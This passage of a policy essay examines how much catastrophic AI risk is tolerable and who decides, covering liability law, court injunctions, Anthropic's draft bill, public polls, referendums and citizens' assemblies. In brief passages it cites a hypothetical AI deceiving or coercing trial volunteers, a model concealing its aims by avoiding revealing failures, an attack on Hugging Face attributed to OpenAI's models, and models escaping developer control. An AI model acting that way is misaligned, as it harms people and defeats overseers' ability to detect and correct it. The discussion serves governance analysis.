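Suppose a monitoring system would cost an AI developer $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 0.8% to 0.3%. It would prevent an expected loss of $50 million a year (0.5% of $10 billion), so a developer that does without it is negligent. A second system, also costing $20 million a year, would cut the chance from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would prevent an expected loss of only $10 million a year, so the developer may leave it out.

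The developer can then lawfully run a 0.3% yearly risk. Nobody chose that figure, which depends on the cost of safeguards and would fall if the second system became cheaper. In principle, keeping the model off the market is also a precaution, and its burden is the full value the model would have had. But courts seldom ask whether a whole activity was worth its risks.

HSE's test of gross disproportion favours safety more strongly. It comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of an underground road gave way. The board objected to the cost of shoring up its roads, but the Court of Appeal held that the employer has to prove the disproportion. The judges did not say how many times greater than the benefit the cost must be. If the multiple is at least three, the developer in the example would have to buy the second system, because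 its $20 million cost is less than three times the $10 million benefit, and the permitted risk would fall from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Both tests depend on somebody being able to pay damages. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would remove a one-in-100,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Under the Hand formula, the developer must install it because the expected loss is $50 million. But a developer worth $500 billion expects to pay only $5 million in damages, so it saves $25 million by being negligent. If the catastrophe leaves no working courts or nobody to sue, the expected damages are zero.

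Congress has sometimes widened this gap on purpose. It capped the total compensation for a nuclear accident to get private companies to build reactors, and by the 1970s the cap was $560 million. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power* (1978), partly because it expected Congress to provide more after a disaster.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes two ways to fix liability law. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. And when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

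His example is an AI system that a company uses to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The harm is limited, but the developer has released a system that will hurt people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have done far worse. A self-driving car that fails to see a cyclist would not qualify, because the failure doesn't suggest a larger danger.

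The size of the award follows from the risk. Take a release with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in damage that no company could pay. The expected damage is $500 million. If the same release has a 2% chance of a near miss that does $10 million in harm, the court would have to charge

$$\frac{\$500\text{ million}}{0.02} = \$25\text{ billion}$$

after the near miss for the developer to face the full expected cost of its decision. The attraction is that no official has to approve anything. The developer, which knows the model best, still decides whether to release it, but at a price that includes other people's losses.

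The award in this example is 2,500 times the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. An award of nine times the $10 million harm would be $90 million, less than half a percent of the amount the formula produces. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. A statute could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

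A second difficulty is that the jury would need to know the chance of catastrophe. If it believed an expert who put the chance at one in 10,000, the award would be $250 billion. A trial would not improve on the estimate in the developer's risk report, although lawyers on both sides would at least attack it. Some catastrophes might also come without warning. A model capable of hiding its aims has a reason to avoid small failures that would reveal them, and without such failures its developer would pay no damages beforehand.

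Courts also can't rule on a real near miss unless someone sues. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits Weil's description fairly well, but a court would hear such a case only if the victim preferred a trial to a settlement.

Insurance would not remove these problems, although it could make more money available to victims. In comments published by LawAI (2025), Weil and Mackenzie Arnold advised California to use insurance to complement clear liability rather than replace it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone can't ensure safety.

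### What courts have done with AI so far

The rulings of 2025 and early 2026 concern ordinary harms, but a few touch on how much risk a company may take. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. His lawyers argued that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up statements about people. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI and rejected this argument because it would put the company at fault for operating ChatGPT at all, however carefully. Such a rule would impose strict liability rather than require negligence. The judge examined OpenAI's precautions and warnings but did not review its decision to release the model.

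Two days later a federal judge in Florida ruled the other way on a related point. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself was suing Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used heavily. The judge let her argue that the app was a defective product. In most US states, a jury hearing such a claim can consider whether a safer design was feasible, which is a question about acceptable risk. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided that question.

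In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, and awarded $200 million in punitive damages on top of about $43 million in compensation. In February 2026 the trial judge declined to overturn the verdict. Juries are evidently willing to punish a company for how it deployed an automated system. But the punitive damages were less than five times the compensation, and the case concerned people who had already been hurt.

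### Asking a judge to stop an experiment

In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case that September because the US government's part in the project was too small for American environmental law to apply. She noted that the debate over the collider's safety concerned more people than just physicists, but she didn't take a side. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough to give someone the right to sue.

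European courts also declined to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt to the Large Hadron Collider in August 2008. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010 because even someone who alleges the end of the world has to explain coherently how it would happen. A general distrust of the laws of physics wasn't enough, since otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any experiment.

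Eric Johnson, a law professor, thought that judges could do better than this. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he first showed why the usual methods fail. A court considering an injunction weighs the harm on each side. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, which is in the range US agencies use, the loss is $80 quadrillion. The expected loss is then $80 million at a probability of one in a billion, which is small compared with the cost of the collider, but $8 billion at one in ten million, which is large enough to matter. If the judge treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero justifies an injunction, and the same reasoning would stop almost anything. The decision therefore depends on a probability that the judge can't calculate, and nearly everyone who can calculate it has a career in particle physics.

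Johnson proposed examining the people and the process that produced the number. A judge who can't follow the physics can still ask whether the theory is new and untested, whether the scientists have made errors before, whether they have been too ready to believe one another, and whether they have an interest in the result. CERN's safety case had changed over the years. Physicists first thought that such a machine could not make black holes, then relied on a theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which nobody has observed, and later added arguments from the survival of dense stars.

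A formula from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* shows why this matters. If *A* stands for "the safety argument is sound", then

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Johnson's questions are about that chance, which a judge is reasonably well placed to assess because judges regularly decide whether an expert witness was careless or biased.

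Johnson's method suits AI better than it suited the collider. CERN had a strong argument from nature because cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of roughly 100,000 complete runs of the collider in the Earth's atmosphere without destroying the planet. No such record exists for frontier models. Their developers write most of the safety arguments themselves, under commercial pressure, and Johnson would tell a judge to examine those circumstances.

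But the method only gives the judge a reason to distrust a risk estimate. It doesn't provide a better estimate or establish how much risk is too much. A citizen who asked a US federal court to halt an AI release would probably fail for the same reason as the men in Hawaii. Government officials can avoid that obstacle if a statute directs them to bring the case.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic called in June 2026 for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. It then circulated a draft federal bill to members of Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The procedure would work like this:

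1. An independent evaluator, whom the developer may pay, assesses the model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an evaluator who finds a risk of the kind the bill covers must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing.
2. The Commerce Department asks the US District Court for the District of Columbia to block the model, and has to make its own detailed case.
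3. A judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. As Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports, the judge must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other federal agency could suspend the model.

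The figures come from California's law, and here too they do not specify how likely the harm must be. That depends on the meaning of "imminent" and on the burden of proof.

A judge who read "imminent" strictly, as a word about time, would allow the release of a model that has a 2% chance each year of helping someone kill thousands of people. If that risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance in any given month is about 0.17%, and no particular attack is ever about to happen. Yet the yearly risk is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million figure that the Dutch government applies to a chemical plant's neighbours. Biological weapons are the hardest case, because a group might need two years to turn a model's advice into an attack.

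Judges have read "imminent" more broadly under a federal hazardous waste law, where a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if the illness comes years later. On that reading, the threat from a weapons-capable model begins with its release. Congress could settle the matter by defining the word. The choice between the two readings would affect the permitted risk more than changing the figure of 50 deaths to 20 or 200.

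### What the burden of proof decides

In an ordinary civil case, the side with the burden has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. This is sensible when a mistake in either direction costs about the same. With *p* as the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the expected loss from wrongly releasing it and *C* the cost of wrongly blocking it, the order does more good than harm when

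$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If wrongly blocking a safe model and wrongly releasing a dangerous one would each cost $5 billion, a judge should block the model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 50%. If wrongly releasing it would instead cost $1 trillion, the judge should block it when that chance is above about 0.5%. A court that applied the ordinary "more likely than not" standard in the second case would allow the sale of a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous.

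The Commerce Department could answer that a 30% chance is itself a risk, and that it only has to prove the risk exists. The draft's wording allows that reading. But the judge would then have to decide how large a chance is enough, and the figures for deaths and dollars don't help with that. So the draft either sets the tolerance very high, through the burden of proof, or leaves it to one judge. The phrase "without deference" also reverses *Baltimore Gas*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer to specialists on exactly this sort of question. A judge with a few law clerks would have to assess the latest science afresh.

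### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. This omission probably matters less than it seems, because the government's petition would rest entirely on the danger and its lawyers would emphasize it. A cautious judge could still take the omission to mean that Congress wanted such orders to be rare. Calvin's other objection is stronger. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so he thinks it would make a court order harder to get than it is now.

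Others doubted that the Commerce Department would have a strong case to bring. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator picked by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He wants the government to take a model down before arguing about it, because some AI catastrophes would be permanent.

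That is roughly what happened to Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on its models without going to court. The experience gives Anthropic good reason to want judges to review such government actions, though it also has an obvious self-interest in that review. Hashim thinks the draft protects Anthropic's business, but he also thinks its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

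Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days of the leak. He compared the procedure to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. He argued that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz noted that under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. Cimino accepted that the thresholds of harm should probably be reconsidered and promised to narrow the language on overriding state law. He also said the bill would not replace export controls, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that stops every other agency from suspending a model.

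Anthropic worded its position differently to California's governor on 28 October, saying that officials should be able to seek court orders against models that pose a "serious risk" to the public, according to Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. On its face, that is an easier test to meet than "imminent". However, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in the Senate's bill.

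Amodei answered the critics in early December in a post that 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translated in full. He took responsibility for the draft, which he had not read, and conceded that it overrode too much state law and looked too much like a complete bill. He promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, as well as the power to delay a release on safety grounds.

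He still saw a role for the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to follow a rigorous process and may approve more than it should, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be stricter. The Benzene case partly supports him, since losing in court made OSHA measure the risk properly. But that took OSHA seven years, during which workers breathed the higher concentration. The US drug regulator is also evidence against his view. It can refuse a new medicine without a judge's approval, the manufacturer has to prove that the medicine is safe and effective, and critics more often accuse the regulator of being too strict than too lax.

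Much of the rigour Amodei wants comes from making an agency give reasons that a judge will read, and the agency can give them after it has stopped a release as well as before. The order matters because a company can still sell a model after a delay, but nobody can recall one whose weights are public. In these replies, neither Cimino nor Amodei offered to drop the word "imminent" or move the burden of proof to the developer.

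## Public votes, surveys and citizens' assemblies

A judge hearing a petition under Anthropic's draft bill might have to decide how much danger the public should bear without knowing how much it would accept. There are three common ways to ask the public. A survey collects quick answers from a sample of people. A referendum counts the choices of everyone who votes. A *mini-public*, such as a citizens' assembly, is a group chosen by lot that hears evidence and debates it before reaching a conclusion. Any of the results can be presented as "the public's view", but they can differ a great deal.

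### Surveys of acceptable risk

Polls on AI catastrophe mostly ask whether people are worried, and most are. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. An Australian survey of 933 people went further and asked about the risks they would accept. One of its researchers, Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that:

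- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation;
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay;
- half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Australians clearly want caution, but it is hard to tell from these answers how much risk they would accept. Someone who rejects a 1% risk might accept 0.5%, or might reject even one in a billion, and people who prefer 0.5% to 5% may find both far too high. The answers also depend heavily on how vividly people imagine what they would lose by waiting, since a 60-year-old who supports a 50-year delay gives up nearly all the personal benefit of advanced AI.

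"As safe as aviation" is ambiguous too. Noetel puts the risk of flying at one death in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If using an AI model may be as dangerous as taking a flight, someone who uses one ten times a day may run a yearly risk of death of

$$\frac{10 \times 365}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}200}$$

If AI may instead kill as many people each year as flying does, the average annual risk across eight billion people is about one in 53 million. This second standard is about 6,500 times stricter than the first, and someone who wants aviation-level safety could mean either.

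People also struggle to tell small probabilities apart. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys on health protection in 1999 and found that the amount people would pay often rose far less than in proportion to the risk removed. Someone who would pay $50 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death should pay roughly $500 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance, but many people give similar answers to both. Pollsters could check for this in AI surveys by asking separate random groups whether they would accept a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. If about half of each group refused, the answers would reflect a general fear of catastrophe rather than a limit on acceptable risk.

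A choice experiment might do better, because it makes people give something up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals with randomly varied features, such as whether the aim was safety or innovation. Researchers could vary the chance of catastrophe and the length of a delay in the same way, then estimate how long people would wait for a given reduction in risk.

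### How the question changes the answer

Survey support for a policy can depend more on the alternative offered than on the policy itself. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when it was mandatory safety standards. An advocate who quotes only one of these figures can make the ban look popular or unpopular.

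Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults about a pause on some AI research, in more neutral terms than the pollster YouGov had used. It found 51% support, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's versions.

Questions about how likely a catastrophe is show the same problem. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that in October 2025, 25% of Australians believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that when a September 2026 poll for Politico gave Americans a scale instead, 78% chose an answer that acknowledged some risk of AI destroying humanity. The format may explain some of the difference, because a person who thinks the chance is 2% could easily answer "no" to the first question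 and "a small risk" to the second. Americans may also be more worried than Australians, and the polls were about a year apart.

Opinion was much more divided when the Politico poll asked about a trade-off between safety and US leadership. Of the respondents, 43% found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in exchange for safer systems, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead.

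The views of people who attend events about AI risk are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that, before a Harvard event began, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The study attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to its own survey, which worded the question differently and offered ranges instead of a blank for a number.

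### Whom people want to decide

Several surveys have asked who should be in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in spring 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) polled another 2,000 that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), from a Swiss technical university, includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland.

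| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" was the most common answer; multinational and public-private partnerships led among the institutions |
| Bryson Gillette | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific organisations and national regulators led; AI companies came fourth |
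| EPFL AI Center | Who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI? | Swiss government 31%, don't know 27%, independent oversight bodies 17%, technology companies 6% |
| AI Policy Institute | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |

Few people want companies to decide alone, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues held a similar view. But people don't agree on who should decide instead, and many have no view. Sargent and colleagues interpret their question as being about oversight, although it asks who should *run* the systems. A person could trust a company to run a model and still want a regulator to set the limit on risk.

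Some of the support is also shallow. Among AI workers in Bryson Gillette's poll, "heavily regulated development" was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. In the same poll, people who knew least about what AI can already do were the most inclined to leave decisions to the companies building it.

Answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to action, so surveys can't show what people would do about their opinions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, well behind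 jobs and children. Days before the November 2026 election, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A politician who accepts more risk than these voters want may still lose very few votes over it, which weakens elections as a check on whoever decides how much risk is acceptable.

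### Two votes on nuclear power

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and then held a referendum on whether to start it. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters said no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant's reactor has never run.

The vote settled whether the plant would open, and that decision has lasted almost 50 years, while no AI developer's safety policy has gone three years without a rewrite. But the result doesn't show how much risk Austrians would have tolerated. Voters could only choose yes or no, whether they wanted no chance of a meltdown or would have accepted a one-in-a-million chance each year. Some weren't voting about the reactor at all. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost. He stayed and won the next election, but the hint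 had given his opponents another reason to vote no, and the margin was so narrow that they could have decided the outcome.

Sweden voted on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The ballot had three options:

| Option | What it proposed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish and use up to twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allowed | 18.9% |
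| 2 | The same, with public ownership of major power plants and more energy saving | 39.1% |
| 3 | Build no more, and close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

The rest cast blank votes. The politicians who wrote the ballot had made every option end nuclear power eventually, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently. Supporters of a slow phase-out won a combined 58%, but they had split over ownership, which has little to do with safety.

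Sweden's referendum was advisory. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, then dropped the deadline in the 1990s. Six reactors still run, and the law once again allows new ones. Changing course was reasonable as worries about the climate grew, but it meant the vote settled much less than Austria's.

A yes-or-no vote works best for a single, well-defined project. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a campaign statement that would give the public this kind of decision over superintelligence. According to AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears*, the statement calls for a ban until there is significant public approval and broad scientific agreement that such systems can be safe. A referendum could measure the approval, but somebody would first have to define superintelligence. After a yes vote, somebody would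 still have to decide which safeguards were good enough for each new model, and voters can't do that every few months.

### How a mini-public works

A mini-public gives ordinary people some of the time and information that a referendum doesn't. The usual procedure is:

1. Organisers write to thousands of people picked at random.
2. From those willing to take part, they draw a second lottery, weighted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other traits.
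3. Members read briefing papers and question experts who disagree with one another.
4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with trained facilitators to stop anyone from dominating.
5. They vote or write recommendations.

A citizens' assembly gives the judgement to people who mostly had no position before, unlike the Sizewell inquiry, where organised objectors argued in front of a planning lawyer. The main trade-off, according to Weinberg (2026) in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, is that small groups can examine a question in depth but leave almost everybody out, whereas referendums and open consultations reach many people who have had little chance to think it through.

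In 2017, South Korean President Moon Jae-in suspended construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a citizens' panel to advise on whether to finish them. He had campaigned on a promise to stop the project, but by the time he took office, builders had completed almost 30% of the work and spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion).

A committee led by a former Supreme Court judge polled about 20,000 people by telephone and drew 500 from those willing to serve. The 471 who completed the process spent a month studying a briefing book and online lectures, with arguments from both sides, and then met for three days in October.

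| | Finish the reactors | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone poll | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When the committee asked them to choose one side, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to stop. Both sides had gained support, mainly because undecided people made up their minds. A survey that forced everyone to choose in August could have produced quite a different majority.

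In response to a separate question, 53.2% of the panel wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The government followed both recommendations, resuming construction while keeping its plan to phase out nuclear power. The next president, Yoon Suk Yeol, abandoned the phase-out after taking office in 2022.

A royal commission recommended that South Australia look into storing other countries' nuclear waste, which it thought could earn more than A$100 billion over the life of the project. In 2016, Premier Jay Weatherill had a jury of about 50 people identify the issues that the public should discuss. A second jury of roughly 350 then met for six days to consider under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste.

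About two-thirds of the jurors answered that it should not do so under any circumstances. In their report, they wrote little about the probability of a leak. They doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to manage such a project, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. This was a sensible way for lay people to approach a technical question. They couldn't check every number themselves, so they examined the people who produced the numbers, as judges would under Eric Johnson's proposal.

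Weatherill still proposed a referendum after the verdict, with a veto for the Aboriginal community at any chosen site. But the opposition party had already turned against the project, and he dropped the project in 2017. The jury's report had no legal force, but the jury probably helped to end the project.

Both groups judged a specific project, including its benefits, costs and managers, and neither government asked its citizens for a maximum probability of disaster. Judging a project is probably easier than choosing between one in 10,000 and one in a million, so the same methods may not work as well for setting a numerical limit.

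### Citizens' panels on AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, made an early attempt to survey the public about AI risk in June 2023. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, ranked short statements about what mattered most to them in making AI safe. They saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could also add their own.

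The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, and participants wrote all of the top five. The top statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The bottom statement was a call to get rid of regulations and let the technology "run wild". Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI at a roundtable. OpenAI had agreed to attend and to consider and respond to the report.

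This was closer to a survey than to a citizens' assembly, because nearly all of the participants ranked short statements without hearing evidence or talking to one another. A company can learn from such a ranking that people care more about oversight than about any particular danger, but not how much risk they would accept.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss in small groups how chatbots should behave, for example when giving advice.

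The Swiss assembly of November 2025 was much smaller but gave its members more time. The EPFL AI Center sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses and got 734 replies. Only 177 people, about 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend for four days. They were better educated than the other respondents and included fewer people on the political right. A weighted lottery for the 40 places partly corrected this, but it couldn't correct for any other differences between people who would spend two weekends discussing AI and those who wouldn't.

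A group of 40 is also too small to measure opinion precisely. If half the population would reject some level of risk after studying it, a perfectly random group of 40 would usually include between 14 and 26 people who would reject it, so chance alone could produce a clear majority either way. In a panel of 471, the size of the Korean one, chance would rarely move the result by more than about five percentage points.

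The Swiss members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a label for human-made work and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the proposals specifies an acceptable probability of that happening.

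The organisers of these three exercises did not ask participants to set a level of catastrophic risk. Members of the Swiss assembly chose their own issues and could have raised this one, but they had four days to cover all of AI policy, and most people would rather discuss jobs than catastrophic risk.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

An advocate of citizens' assemblies argued in August 2026 that, in AI governance, an assembly should say what society values and how much risk it will bear, and should later review whether institutions acted legitimately. The advocate thought assemblies should not diagnose technical incidents or choose emergency responses, but could agree in advance on what officials may do during an emergency.

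Citizens' assemblies are clearly unsuited to emergencies. The Korean panel reported about three months after the government set up its committee, while OpenAI's monitoring rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false. Diagnosing the problem also requires specialists, and spreading detailed knowledge of a weakness can be dangerous.

Setting the tolerance is the more promising task for an assembly, because it is mostly a value judgement and can wait a few months. But the assembly would still need technical help. Someone has to tell members which harms the limit covers, over what period and compared with what baseline, and explain the downsides of each option. A useful exercise might offer yearly limits of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in a million, explain which models each would probably keep off the market, and let members propose a different limit.

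It would be worth running several such assemblies separately with the same evidence. If one accepted a risk of one in 1,000 and another only one in a million, each figure would mostly reflect the group or its facilitators. If all the figures were within a factor of ten of each other, a legislature would have a much better reason to take them seriously. Even if their figures differed, the assemblies could agree on a rule, such as barring developers from releasing a model when independent experts can't rule out a particular danger.

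Ordinary people are also suited to reviewing conduct, as criminal juries show. But in hindsight, people tend to overestimate how easy a disaster was to foresee, and they may be too forgiving of a reckless decision that turned out well. An assembly would get a fairer picture by reviewing a random selection of release decisions, most of them uneventful, than by meeting only after a catastrophe. It would also need the power to demand documents, because otherwise the company under review would control most of the evidence.

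### Framing, secrecy, power and borders

Whoever writes the question can exclude an answer, as Sweden's politicians did. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it could not act on, such as one participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made sense for an exercise meant to design tests for language models, but the published ranking can't show how many people would rather have no AI.

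Framing can also be subtler. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and helped to pay for it, and one of the centre's professors gave the introductory lecture and some of the expert evidence. Members left with a more favourable view of AI. They also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the examples. This doesn't prove bias. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and learning more about AI may have reassured them. But people would rightly be very suspicious of an AI company that ran an assembly structured the same way. The Korean approach, in which opposing sides both supply material, is a better model, and members should also be able to call their own witnesses.

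AI tools could let tens of thousands of people deliberate at once, as Weinberg hopes, but they create another framing problem. He warns that automated summaries tend to smooth over disagreement and leave out unusual views, and that a few private firms, mainly large AI laboratories, control much of the technology. If one of these laboratories' models summarised what citizens thought about limits on AI, the laboratory would have influence over the rules that apply to it.

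Some of the evidence is secret. An assembly in the United States couldn't see the classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the White House hasn't even published its criteria. Members can decide how much risk of an attack is tolerable without knowing how the attack works, but they need a trustworthy estimate of that risk, which would have to come from officials or companies. Giving members security clearance would partly solve this, but a group that an intelligence agency has vetted no longer resembles the population.

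Governments and companies can also ignore the result. South Korea's government did what its panel recommended, South Australia's premier looked for a way to avoid following his jury's recommendation, and OpenAI had promised only to listen and respond. The Swiss proposals are a "working basis" that no authority has to answer. Making an assembly's decision binding would fix this, but voters couldn't remove 40 members who chose badly, and the assembly would have disbanded before anyone found out. Requiring the government to publish its reasons for departing from a recommendation would keep it accountable.

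National votes and assemblies leave out people in other countries, who never get to consent. Austria's referendum kept the Zwentendorf nuclear power station closed, but Austrians had no vote on Temelín, which Czechoslovakia began building about 60 kilometres from their border in the 1980s. An American assembly on frontier AI would leave out far more people. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change, recruited 100 members by lottery from around the world. If an assembly of that size matched the world's population, about four members would be American. The US government seems very unlikely to let such an assembly decide what American companies may release.

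## Dividing the decision among institutions

A citizens' assembly could choose how much risk to tolerate but couldn't test a model against that limit, while a developer can run the tests but gains from a lenient limit. Several recent proposals therefore give the five decisions to different bodies. Three from 2026 divide them quite differently, and only one would have anyone set a maximum failure rate.

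### A public failure rate and a statistical test

*Bounding the Black Box*, published in April by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, separates the value judgement from the measurement. In Stage One, a public authority sets δ, the highest failure rate it will accept. After consulting the developer, it also sets ε, the range of variation the system must handle, such as glare on a camera lens.

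In Stage Two, the developer or an outside tester estimates the actual failure rate without looking inside the model. For a system that recognises images, the test works like this:

1. Take a picture that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, all within ε.
2. For each copy, record how confident the system is in its favourite wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and rescale them if they don't.
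4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes only if the total is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl illustrate this with an emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They present this as a proof of concept and have not certified a real brake.

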